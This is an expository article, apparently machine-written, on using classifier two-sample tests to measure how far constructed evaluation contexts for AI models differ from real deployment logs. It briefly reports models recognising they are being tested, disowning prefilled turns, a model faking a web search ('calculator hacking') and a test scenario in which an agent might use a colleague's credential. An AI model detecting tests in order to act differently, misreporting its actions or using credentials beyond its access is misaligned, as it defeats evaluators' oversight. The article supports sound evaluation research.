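# Classifier tests for telling constructed AI contexts from real deployment logs

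## Constructed contexts, deployment logs and the basic test

A classifier two-sample test (C2ST) is a statistical method for testing whether two collections of data differ. An analyst labels every item by the collection it came from, trains a classifier on part of the pool to predict the labels, and measures its accuracy on the rest. The accuracy is near one half if the classifier found no difference between the collections, and near one if they hardly overlap. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the method to grade synthetic data such as generated images. Evaluators of AI language models can also use it to compare conversations or work sessions they have built with records of real use.

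A language model produces each reply from its context, which consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any tool output, and sometimes notes from earlier sessions. A deployment log records what a model saw and did in real use. A constructed context is a conversation history, agent session or memory store that evaluators make to put a model in a chosen state. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, and a memory store is the set of notes about a user or project that an assistant saves and reads in later sessions. The prefix is the part of the context that is fixed before the tested model produces its next turn. Evaluators supply the prefix, watch what the model does next, and take that as a sign of what it would do in the same state in deployment.

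### Why evaluators build long contexts

Some behaviour appears only after more history than a single question in a fresh chat provides. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), a benchmark in which models narrate a simulated world for twenty steps, a ten-step test would have missed 37% of the first self-contradictions in one group of models and 56% in another. In *ContextEcho* (2026), Ding, Yu and colleagues used 57 real sessions, mostly coding, with 28 to 2,484 user turns each. They copied the context at chosen points, asked a model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy. One model said it had no preference among programming languages when asked after meaningless filler text, but chose Python when asked after the real session. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models dropped by at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner.

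The loss often appeared at the earliest point the researchers measured and did not grow steadily from there. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects slow decay, with a median onset after 73 interactions, but it bases this on a simulation and not on measurements of working agents. The better-supported reason for testing in long contexts is that behaviour depends on what has accumulated in them, which is distinct from their length.

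Waiting for such states to arise is slow and costly. Filling a memory store, for example, can take six months of use. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) screened more than 500 people to get 38 who used a study chatbot for two weeks, at $75 each. Participants averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), while some current models accept more than a million tokens. Public data does not fill the gap, because conversations in WildChat, a widely used collection of real chats, average 2.5 turns. Developers hold far richer logs, but these are private and, as OpenAI notes, labs usually cannot share them with outside researchers.

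### How they build them

The most controllable method is to have a model write the whole history. In *Modular Techniques for Synthetic Long-Context Data Generation*, Subramanian and Verma (2025) start with a short business scenario, like a refund request, and have a model add complications such as fraud checks and privacy law. The model then writes the dialogue in blocks, using each block as the seed for the next, until the conversation is long enough. The prompts specify typos, hesitations, and a user who may be clear, confused or abusive. The assistants stay formal and patient whatever the user does, and in the example configuration no scenario takes place in the United States. Real support logs don't follow these rules, so a classifier could detect the regularities that the rules create.

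Another method keeps a real prefix and adds a synthetic continuation. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut public coding sessions at a natural break and had a second model, the auditor, write the next user messages and tool results for up to three exchanges. In one scenario, the agent has to push code, its own credential fails, and a colleague's valid credential sits in a nearby file. A judge model then compared transcripts with real ones in pairs and picked the more realistic of each pair. The realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the transcript being tested, was 0.42 for the continuations. Against the same real transcripts, it was 0.43 for the untouched source sessions and 0.29 for audits that the auditor invented from scratch. The comparison rests on only ten source sessions, and because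 a continuation adds at most three exchanges, much of what the judge read may have been real text.

A replayed log goes further and keeps everything up to the tested model's turn. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a procedure in which OpenAI staff take a de-identified conversation, drop everything after a chosen user message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. The only invented part is the pairing of an old history with a new model. Continuing the replay requires further invention, because the new model may call tools whose results nobody recorded or say things the user never replied to.

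Simulated users behave in distinctive ways. The one in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which replays recorded coding sessions with new agents, reads every tool call and asks only for what the real user asked for in the recording. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulator that works from a profile of the whole session and its final files, so the simulated user may start out knowing what the real one worked out only at the end. That would fit the finding in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) that real users reveal 56% of their task in the first turn, while general-purpose models prompted to play users reveal a much larger share.

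Evaluators can also skip the conversation and write the memory it would have left. Jain and colleagues come closest to this. They had a model read each participant's chats in chunks of 5,000 tokens and distil a profile of the user, which they then put in the tested model's context. This memory was constructed, but from real chats. A fully synthetic memory would start with an invented user.

### When the built state is unlike a real one

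The first danger is that the measured behaviour does not carry over to deployment. Jain and colleagues measured how often models give advice that never suggests the user did anything wrong, in cases where the user was at fault. With no context Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 30% of the time. Random synthetic chats of matching length added 9 percentage points, the participants' real chats 12, and the memory profiles 45. For Llama 4 Scout the synthetic chats added 15 points and the real ones 25, while the profiles made no significant difference. A synthetic history was thus a fair stand-in for a real one with Gemini and a poorer one with Llama, and neither predicted the effect of a memory profile. (The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may account for part of their effect.)

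A constructed history can even reverse a conclusion. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a stock-trading simulation while messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. The newer models kept to the goal over 30 steps of their own, but Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift when they took over a 30-step history in which the weaker GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Which result matters in practice depends on how often deployed models inherit a weaker model's unfinished work, and we need deployment logs to find that out.

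Some mismatches are harmless, though. Ding and colleagues found that shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work shifted a model's manner about as much as the intact session did, so a crude substitute would have worked for that one behaviour.

The second danger is that the model recognises the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Some writers, including Lim and Neo, also use the term for any change in behaviour that follows. Ability and tendency can differ greatly. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify whole transcripts as tests or real traffic, it flagged at least 98.9% of those from every ordinary evaluation they tried, compared with 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The giveaways were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions. The model mentioned evaluations much less often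 when unprompted, with its reasoning doing so in 27% of cases in tests for scheming.

Another risk of prefilled histories is that a model may notice it did not write "its" earlier turns. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 histories in which the assistant had already begun to misbehave, then asked whether those turns were its own. It disowned 88% of them. That figure has no control, because the researchers had no comparable misbehaviour that the model had written itself. In a separate experiment with harmless histories, the testing software had inserted hidden formatting tags into the assistant's messages. The model cited the tags as a clue, and its answers changed substantially once the researchers removed them. The tags appeared only in the raw requests, so an evaluator proofreading the transcript on screen would have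 missed them.

### The test in five steps

Evaluators therefore need a way to find differences they did not think to look for, and a C2ST uses a learning algorithm to search for them. Let P be the process that produces deployment logs and Q the process that produces constructed contexts. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, meaning that both samples come from the same distribution and a context contains no information about its origin. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) test this hypothesis as follows, using equal numbers of examples from P and Q.

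1. Label every deployment log 0 and every constructed context 1, and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a discriminator on the training part. (A discriminator is any classifier or judge that has to say whether a context is real or constructed.) Any tuning of its settings also happens here.
4. Have the discriminator label the held-out contexts. The share it gets right is the held-out accuracy.
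5. Compare that accuracy with chance, which is 0.5 when the held-out part contains as many real contexts as constructed ones.

The fourth step uses fresh contexts because a flexible classifier can memorise its training contexts and score perfectly on them without learning any general difference. The fifth step relies on the fact that if P = Q, each held-out label is a coin flip, so the number of correct answers among n contexts follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. For large n, the accuracy is then roughly normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 200 held-out contexts, the standard deviation is the square root of 1/800, or about 0.035. Chance could easily produce an accuracy of 0.53, but would almost never produce 0.64, which is about four standard deviations above the mean.

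The idea of treating a two-sample problem as a classification problem goes back to a 2003 conference on statistics in particle physics and astronomy. Classical tests compare samples on one measurement at a time and lose power quickly when each observation includes many measurements. In *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing*, Friedman proposed training a classifier to reduce each observation to a single score, then running a classical test on the two sets of scores. An analyst who had to train and score on the same data could shuffle the labels many times, retrain each time, and see how large a difference arises by chance.

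Lopez-Paz and Oquab dropped the second test and used held-out accuracy as the statistic, which is easier to interpret. They recommended the method for judging the output of generative models and also tried it on text. With 138 to 394 held-out papers from a machine-learning conference, a small neural network detected the difference between subject categories in every trial. When both samples came from the same category, it wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of trials.

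Researchers began applying C2STs to conversations much later. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) ran a C2ST on real and simulated technical-support chats at the telecommunications company Orange, to their knowledge the first on synthetic task-oriented conversations. When a fine-tuned Gemma model added one customer turn to a real conversation, their strongest discriminator reached an accuracy of 0.64. When the same model wrote the entire conversation, accuracy rose to 0.99. This agrees with Lim and Neo's finding about real prefixes, although a whole synthetic conversation also gives a classifier more evidence. The real chats had at most 49 turns, well short of the states that lead evaluators to construct contexts.

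An evaluator learns fairly little from a rejected null hypothesis alone. Friedman pointed out that null hypotheses are seldom strictly true and that such tests nearly always reject given enough data. Hardly anyone would expect an invented history to match real logs exactly. The classifier's accuracy is more informative, since for the best possible classifier it translates directly into the total variation distance between P and Q, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. The evaluator can also learn what to repair from the contexts that the classifier labels correctly with most confidence.

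A result near 0.5 is harder to trust, because real classifiers fall short of the best possible one. They are limited by capacity (how complex a pattern they can learn) and by sample size. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) presents a test case in which the best possible accuracy was 0.65, but a network with too few units scored about 0.5, as did one trained on too few samples. Both errors make constructed contexts look more realistic than they are. Choosing the most flexible classifier does not solve the problem, because it needs more training data, which leaves fewer contexts for scoring.

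Feature access, meaning which parts of a context the discriminator is allowed to read, also limits the result. Veyret and colleagues had a model translate every chat into polite English before a simple word-counting classifier read it. Accuracy fell by only 0.02 on average, so the classifier had not been relying mainly on spelling and tone. By contrast, a discriminator that read only the visible text of the histories in Wang and colleagues' experiment could have scored 0.5, even though hidden tags in those histories gave the tested model the answer.

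## What an accuracy figure says about realism

When the classes are balanced, simple algebra converts a discriminator's accuracy into a minimum for the distance between constructed contexts and deployment logs. The actual distance, which may be larger, limits how much the tested model's behaviour can differ between the two. The accuracy also depends on how long the contexts are.

### From accuracy to distance

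As before, P is the distribution of deployment logs and Q the distribution of constructed contexts. Any discriminator divides all possible contexts into a set A, which it labels constructed, and the rest, which it labels real. It is right about a constructed context with probability Q(A), and about a real one with probability 1 − P(A). If half of the contexts are constructed, its accuracy is

a = ½ [Q(A) + 1 − P(A)] = ½ + ½ [Q(A) − P(A)].

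The best possible discriminator uses the set A that makes Q(A) − P(A) as large as possible, namely all the contexts that Q produces more often than P does. That largest difference is the total variation distance (TV), so

best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

No other choice of A does better. If a trained discriminator has true accuracy a, TV is therefore at least 2a − 1. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both results to check whether two road tests of a self-driving car covered comparable traffic.

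An accuracy of 0.52 thus implies a TV of at least 0.04, an accuracy of 0.65 at least 0.30, and an accuracy of 0.98 at least 0.96. These are true accuracies over an unlimited supply of fresh contexts, which held-out accuracy estimates with some sampling error. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) describes TV as the share of one distribution's probability that would have to move to turn it into the other. At an accuracy of 0.65, an evaluator would have to replace at least 30% of the constructed contexts to make the collection match the logs. This does not mean that 30% of them are recognisable fakes, since a slight oddity in all of them could produce the same accuracy.

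The accuracy sets no upper limit on TV. A discriminator that scores 0.52 may have found nearly all of the difference, or it may have missed some of it because it is too weak. In a test case from Bischoff and colleagues, for instance, an undersized network made a TV of 0.30 look like zero.

The formula also requires balanced classes. If nine contexts in ten are real, a discriminator that labels every context real has an accuracy of 0.9 without distinguishing the classes at all. Michel and Näf avoid this problem by using the accuracy within each class. TV is at least the accuracy on real contexts plus the accuracy on constructed ones, minus 1. This bound holds for any mix of classes and any cutoff (the score above which the discriminator labels a context constructed).

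The choice of cutoff can decide whether the test detects a difference. Michel and Näf simulated two distributions that were identical except that 1% of the points in one came from a displaced cluster, which makes the TV just under 0.01. They trained a random forest, a standard general-purpose classifier, and applied it to 10,000 points from each. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it did no better than chance. With a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 75 points from the distribution with the displaced cluster and 13 from the other, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand trials. The overall accuracy was only 0.503. A construction pipeline that goes wrong once in a hundred contexts could produce the same pattern, and an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would miss the fault.

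### What a known distance would guarantee about behaviour

Suppose an evaluator somehow knew the TV. Let b(x) be the probability that the tested model shows some behaviour after the prefix x. The deployment rate of the behaviour is the average of b over P, and the test rate is its average over Q. Subtracting one from the other gives

test rate − deployment rate = Σ b(x) [q(x) − p(x)],

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of the prefix under P and Q. Since b(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the behaviour always occurs where q exceeds p and never occurs elsewhere. In that case the sum equals the TV. The two rates can therefore differ by at most TV, in either direction.

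This guarantee covers every behaviour that depends on the context, including those nobody has thought to measure. If the TV were 0.04 and a model flattered the user in 30% of constructed contexts, it would do so in 26% to 34% of real ones. With a TV of 0.30, the range would be 0% to 60%. For a graded score, the average can shift by at most the TV times the length of the scale. On the 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner used by Ding and colleagues, that is three times the TV.

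The difference in a behaviour's rate between real and synthetic histories also gives a lower bound on the TV between them. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the rate differed by 10 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, so the TV is at least 0.10, apart from sampling error, and some discriminator could reach an accuracy of 0.55 or more.

The guarantee is nearly useless for rare behaviour because it limits the absolute difference between the test and deployment rates, not their ratio. One fault Williams and colleagues tracked is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 production turns of GPT-5.4. With a TV of 0.04, the rate in a test could be anything from zero to about 4,035 per 100,000. Guaranteeing that the test rate is at least half the deployment rate would require a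 TV below 0.00018, which corresponds to a best accuracy of 0.50009. Detecting such a small margin over chance would take tens of millions of held-out contexts.

In the worst case, the constructed contexts leave out the situation that triggers a fault. Suppose 4% of deployment logs contain a failed tool call, no constructed context does, and the two collections are otherwise alike. The TV is 0.04 and the best possible accuracy is 0.52, which most evaluators would accept. If a fault occurs only after failed tool calls, and after about 0.9% of them, it will appear about 35 times in 100,000 real turns and never in the test. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour, so such an omission could matter in practice.

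The guarantee also assumes that b is the same function in both settings, meaning that the same model with the same tools reacts to the same prefix in the same way. Williams and colleagues forecast only 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, about one twentieth of the actual rate, although their prefixes came from real conversations. Most of the error came from differences between the replay environment and production, which a discriminator that read only the prefixes could not have detected. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error in any of their 20 categories for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even a faithful replay needs enough data. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit of its experiments at behaviours that occur once in 200,000 messages.

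A high accuracy can also cause needless alarm. Suppose a construction pipeline writes dates as 2026-12-05, while the production system writes 5 December 2026. A discriminator that reads the raw text will soon reach an accuracy of 1.0. The TV is then 1, so the guarantee puts no limit on how much behaviour can differ. Yet the tested model may act identically in both collections, since TV gives equal weight to every difference that reveals the source, whether or not the model responds to it.

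An evaluator can get a more relevant number by converting all dates to one format and running the test again. This is valid if the behaviour depends only on what remains after the conversion, because the argument about rates then applies to the converted contexts. Michel and Näf point out that such a reduction can lower the TV but never raise it. Showing that the model ignores the date format is harder. The hidden formatting tags in the experiment by Wang and colleagues might also have seemed harmless, but removing them changed the model's answers.

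### Why longer contexts are easier to detect

Constructed contexts are often hundreds of turns long, and each turn may contain some evidence of its origin. Even weak evidence can add up quickly over that many turns. To model this, suppose that a discriminator gives every turn a score, and that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for real turns and d for constructed ones. The best cutoff for a single turn is d/2, which gives an accuracy of a = Φ(d/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

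Now add up the scores of k independent turns. The gap between the two averages grows to kd, while the standard deviation grows only to √k. With the cutoff halfway between the averages, the accuracy becomes

Φ(kd / 2√k) = Φ(√k · Φ⁻¹(a)).

A discriminator that is right 55% of the time when given one turn is right about 71% of the time when given 20 turns, 90% when given 100 and 99% when given 400. Long constructed contexts therefore hardly overlap with long real ones, even though no single turn looks suspicious.

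Bischoff and colleagues show the same effect with numerical data. They shift a normal distribution by a quarter of a standard deviation in every dimension, which gives an accuracy of 0.55 in any single dimension. Each dimension looks well matched when plotted alone, but accuracy rises as they add dimensions. They describe the high values as correct but surprising.

The general tendency does not depend on normal distributions. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) considers a detector that receives n independent texts from the same source, human or machine. Unless the two sources are identical, the TV between such batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, gives the TV as approximately 1 − exp(−nC), where the constant C measures how much the sources differ.

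The specific figures do depend on three assumptions: that the turns are independent, equally informative and normally scored. Independence is the least realistic. A simulated user who is too polite in one message will probably be too polite in the next, which then adds little new evidence. If the scores of any two turns in the same context have a correlation of 0.1, the calculation changes considerably:

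| Turns | Accuracy if turns are independent | Accuracy if turns have a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

With this modest correlation, the accuracy stays below 0.66 however long the context becomes.

Real conversations show strong overlap of this kind. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained to identify which of three public collections of real chats a user's messages came from. Chance accuracy was 33.3%. The classifier reached 68.8% with only the opening message and 72.5% with all of them, so the later messages together added less than four percentage points.

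Dependence between turns can also make detection easier than the formula predicts. A simulator may write forty messages that each pass as real but all have the same length. The accuracy on one turn is then 0.5, and the formula predicts 0.5 for any number of turns, but a discriminator that reads the whole context could be right nearly every time. Veyret and colleagues studied customer chats that average 20 turns. From their one-turn accuracy of 0.64, the formula predicts about 0.94 for whole conversations, but their classifier reached 0.99.

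Turns also differ in how much they reveal. In the normal model, the strength of each turn's evidence is squared before it is added to the total, so one clumsy turn that a discriminator recognises 90% of the time counts for about as much as 100 turns that it recognises 55% of the time. Fixing a clumsy opening message could therefore improve the score more than polishing every turn after it.

Evaluators cannot compare accuracies from contexts of different lengths. Suppose a classifier scores 0.71 on one pipeline's 20-turn contexts and 0.80 on another's 100-turn contexts. The first pipeline seems more realistic, but if turns are independent, the classifier's one-turn accuracy is 0.55 for the first and only 0.53 for the second. Converting scores to one-turn accuracies is unreliable, since nobody knows the true correlation between turns. The evaluator should cut both sets to the same length and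 run the test again.

The high accuracy on long contexts still reflects a real difference between constructed and deployment contexts. The tested model also receives the whole prefix and could combine the same evidence. But if its next action depends mostly on the last few turns, a discriminator given 400 turns will measure a much larger difference than the one that affects the model's behaviour.

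### Accuracies near 1 and what other scores add

Accuracy becomes uninformative when almost every constructed context is recognisable. Bischoff and colleagues fitted two models to images of the handwritten digit 1, a single normal distribution and a mixture of 20. The mixture's images look clearly better, but a strong classifier separated both models' images from the real ones with an accuracy of 1.0. The limitation comes from TV itself, which is 1 for any two distributions that do not overlap, however near or far apart they are. An evaluator whose constructed contexts are this easy to recognise could improve them greatly and see no change in the score.

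Classifier accuracy on simulated users is already close to this limit. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks taken from WildChat. They had a language model describe the user's behaviour in each conversation and turned the descriptions into numerical vectors. A linear classifier then separated real from simulated users with accuracies between 90.9% and 99.6%. For a more graded measure, they sorted the vectors into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

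They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. On coding, the divergence ranged from 0.246 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.608 for a small Qwen model, compared with 0.028 between two sets of real users. Clustering discards detail, so distributions that hardly overlap in full detail can overlap after clustering. The classifier's accuracies still correlated strongly with this divergence, so they still reflected the models' ranking.

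Evaluators can also get a more powerful test from the discriminator they already have by using its probabilities instead of its accuracy. Most classifiers compute a probability s(x) that a context is constructed, and accuracy depends only on whether that probability is on the correct side of one half. Kim, Lee and Lei (2018), in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, warn that this rounding can reduce a test's power. In *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019) found that every test based on accuracy was less powerful than its counterpart based on probabilities, using simulated data with 100 dimensions and 100 points per sample.

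Log loss is the average of −log of the probability that the discriminator gave to the correct answer, so justified confidence lowers it. Two collections can have the same accuracy of 0.75 but different log losses. If the discriminator is 75% sure about every context and is right 75% of the time, the log loss is 0.81, using logarithms to base 2. If it is correctly certain about half of the contexts and can only guess about the rest, the log loss is 0.50. The first collection has a mild fault throughout, while the second contains many contexts that are plainly identifiable. For the best possible discriminator, 1 minus the log loss equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits. For any other discriminator, it gives a lower limit on that divergence, much as accuracy does for TV.

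AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen constructed context gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. It needs no cutoff and is insensitive to class balance. It isn't on the same scale as accuracy, however. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues proved an upper limit on the AUC of any detector, which *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives as

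AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, the AUC can be as high as 0.68, but the accuracy cannot exceed 0.60. An evaluator who compares one study's AUC with another's accuracy may therefore see a difference in realism where there is none. An AUC of 0.9 implies a TV of at least 0.55.

Log loss and AUC reach their own limits when the distributions stop overlapping, but the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has no upper limit. Cai and colleagues show that the average log-odds, log[s(x)/(1 − s(x))], over one sample estimates it when the classes are balanced. The divergence of a whole context is the sum of what each turn adds, given the turns before it, so dividing by the number of turns gives an average that does not grow merely because the context is longer. But an overconfident discriminator can inflate the estimate without limit, so the evaluator must first check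 that contexts scored at 0.99 are constructed 99% of the time.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that the individual scores also show where the distributions differ. Kim and colleagues add a significance test for each location, and used it to find the shapes that distinguish galaxies that form many stars from those that form few. For constructed contexts, these tests might show that the debugging sessions are convincing but the refund disputes are not.

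Scores can also correct a measured rate. If s(x) is accurate, then (1 − s(x))/s(x) equals the ratio of p(x) to q(x), which is how many times as common a context is in deployment as in the test. Weighting each constructed context by this ratio gives an estimate of the deployment rate. Lu and colleagues reweight driving scenarios this way, but only in the regions where the two road tests differ. The method requires a constructed counterpart for every kind of real context, since weighting cannot recover a missing kind. It also fails when a few contexts receive nearly all of the weight, so Lu and colleagues stop when the difference is large. In their synthetic example, they continue at an accuracy of 0.531 and stop at 0.649, which is far below the accuracies reported for simulated users.

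### Implausible contexts and missing ones

Accuracy combines two requirements for a realistic collection in one number. The first is plausibility, meaning that each constructed context could have come from deployment. The second is coverage, meaning that the collection includes every kind of context that deployment produces.

One pipeline might make perfect contexts half of the time and absurd ones the other half, for example with tool results that no tool would return. Another might make only perfect contexts, but all of them resemble the half of the logs in which the user is cooperative. Both pipelines have a TV of 0.5, so the best possible accuracy is 0.75 in each case. The evaluator could repair the first collection by deleting the absurd contexts. The second needs more contexts, with uncooperative users, and until it has them the evaluation will miss any fault that only those users provoke.

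The accuracy within each class separates these cases. With the absurd contexts, the best discriminator correctly labels every real context but only half of the constructed ones, because the other half look real. With the missing users, it correctly labels every constructed context but only half of the real ones. It labels every cooperative conversation as constructed, since these are twice as common in that collection as in the logs. Reporting the two class accuracies, 1.0 and 0.5 or the reverse, gives readers a clue that the average of 0.75 hides, though the clue weakens as both accuracies approach 1.

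Human reviewers mostly judge plausibility, because they read one context at a time. Veyret and colleagues found that people judged the best simulator's conversations about as realistic as real ones, while the classifier told the two apart with an accuracy of 0.98. The researchers suggest that conversations may look plausible individually but be unrepresentative as a group, though they also say the classifier may have used irrelevant features.

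*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) was an early attempt to measure quality and diversity separately. Its method describes each sentence by two numbers, a human rating and the probability that the tested model gives to the sentence, and trains a small classifier on them. It then splits the classifier's error into a part for quality and a part for diversity. The method suits sentences generated by a single model, but it is harder to apply to a context that several models, a template and a person assembled, because no one can compute the probability of the result.

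Mehri and colleagues get a similar split from their clusters by computing the KL divergence in both directions. One divergence is large when simulators miss behaviours that are common among real users, and the other is large when simulators show behaviours that are rare among real users. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding tasks, the two were almost equal, at 0.260 and 0.256. It missed terse messages, blunt instructions and purely transactional exchanges, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. Drawing half of the conversations from GPT-5.4 reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.246 to 0.226, so adding a second simulator can improve coverage a little, but the combination was still far from the 0.028 between real users.

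Plausibility and coverage scores don't measure proportions, even when both are perfect. Suppose 90% of real sessions are about code and 10% about law, while the constructed collection is 10% code and 90% law. Every context is plausible and no kind is missing, but the TV is 0.8. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) makes this point about precision and recall, the image-generation counterparts of plausibility and coverage. Both can reach 1 for very different distributions, as long as the same items are possible under each. The researchers recommend a full curve showing the trade-off between the two.

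The available metrics for plausibility and coverage also have technical faults. Many draw a ball around each data point, extending to its nearest neighbours, and count how many points from the other collection fall inside. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) reports that such scores respond incorrectly to sample size, since they did not improve when more real images were added to a candidate set, which should improve its coverage. *Position* (2025) tested the current fidelity and diversity metrics with simple sanity checks, and every metric failed many of them.

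For now, it is safer to diagnose a collection by reading the constructed and real contexts that the discriminator labels correctly with the most confidence. The constructed ones show what the pipeline gets wrong, and the real ones show what it never produces.

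## Collecting real and constructed contexts that can be compared

The accuracy of a C2ST depends on which logs the evaluator chooses to represent deployment. An accuracy of 0.7 may result from clumsy construction, but it may also result from using real logs that are a year old or that mostly record one large software project. An evaluator can remove many such differences while collecting the samples, and can estimate the effect of the rest by running a control test on two samples of real logs.

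### Defining the target population

Before collecting anything, the evaluator should write down which product, period, users and stage of a session the constructed contexts are meant to represent, for example "sessions of our coding agent with paying customers in October 2026, cut after the twentieth user message".

The collection period matters because products and habits change within months. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing public collection of real coding-agent sessions, from which Lim and Neo took their prefixes. Between the collection's April and September 2026 releases, the share of sessions from one agent, Claude Code, fell from 85% to 69%, and the share of agent-written code that users kept rose from 44% to 59%. A classifier could therefore distinguish even a perfect imitation of the April sessions from the September ones.

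Temporary anomalies in the logs can also distort a sample. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected public sessions of cloud agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of the 54,299 sessions from two weeks in late 2025, 35,080 were requests for code review, which are rare in the rest of the data. GitHub had probably recorded these requests differently during that time.

A constructed prefix stops partway through the work, whereas a complete log includes the end. Baumann and colleagues found that agents tend to start on a request by reading and searching files, and often finish by saving or publishing their changes. A discriminator could recognise complete logs by that ending alone, so the evaluator should cut the real sessions at points comparable to where the constructed prefixes stop.

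### Matching, and what it hides

Matching means choosing the two samples so that a feature has the same distribution in both. The discriminator can then no longer use that feature, but the test also no longer measures how realistic that feature is in the constructed contexts.

| Matched feature | What the test no longer checks |
|---|---|
| Task | Whether the evaluator chose tasks that users bring |
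| Language | Whether the collection covers the languages that users write in |
| Length | Whether constructed sessions stop too early or run too long |
| Model version | Whether the assistant's turns resemble those of the model in use |
| Date | Whether the contexts reflect recent changes in the product and its use |

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares real and constructed transcripts of the same task. The researchers took the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had an auditor model simulate the rest of the environment. The tested model then judged whether the re-creation or the original was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose the re-creation less than 20% of the time, even with the better of two methods for improving realism. When each re-creation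 was compared with all 50 real sessions, regardless of task, Sonnet chose the re-creations made with the better method 33% of the time and Opus 29%. Matching on task thus made the re-creations easier to recognise, perhaps because the judge could compare two versions of the same work.

Lim and Neo tested whether length affected the results by cutting each continuation and its source session to the same number of turns. The realism win rates barely changed, at 0.44 and 0.45, so length had not been an important clue.

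The model version is harder to match. A new model has no deployment logs before its release, so the assistant's turns in the real sample must come from an older model. The evaluator can have that older model write the assistant's turns in the constructed sample too, but the test then covers only the users, tools and tasks. In the GitHub data, the model is unknown for a quarter of sessions, so an evaluator who needs to match model versions has to drop them.

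A simple inequality shows how much a matched test can miss. Let z be the matched feature, P_z and Q_z its distributions in the real and constructed collections, and p(z) its probability in the real one. Then

TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(P_z, Q_z) + Σ p(z) TV(P given z, Q given z).

A test that matches the constructed sample to the logs on z measures only the last term, the average difference between contexts with the same z. The evaluator should also report how z itself differs between the constructed sample and the logs.

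Matching real and constructed samples on a feature that the construction got wrong hides the fault. If 60% of real sessions contain a correction from the user, only 10% of constructed ones do, and the collections are otherwise alike, a discriminator that labels every session without a correction "constructed" correctly labels 90% of the constructed sessions and 60% of the real ones, for an accuracy of 0.75. If the evaluator first balances the samples on corrections, the best possible accuracy drops to 0.5, and the test no longer reveals that the simulated users are too agreeable. This fault is plausible because the Claude Code users that Baumann and colleagues studied interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns.

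Evaluators can reasonably match real logs to constructed contexts on the properties they set in advance, and leave unmatched the properties the pipeline was supposed to imitate. For example, if the evaluator specified exactly 20 turns, the real logs should also have 20 turns. But if the length depends on when a simulated user ends the conversation, the test should examine length too.

The evaluator can make the samples match by discarding constructed contexts that don't fit the logs, which preserves the target population. Discarding logs instead would replace that population with one the pipeline happened to cover. After trimming the constructed sample, the evaluator should measure the tested model's behaviour on the contexts that remain, because the classifier's accuracy applies only to those.

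### Keeping users and projects together

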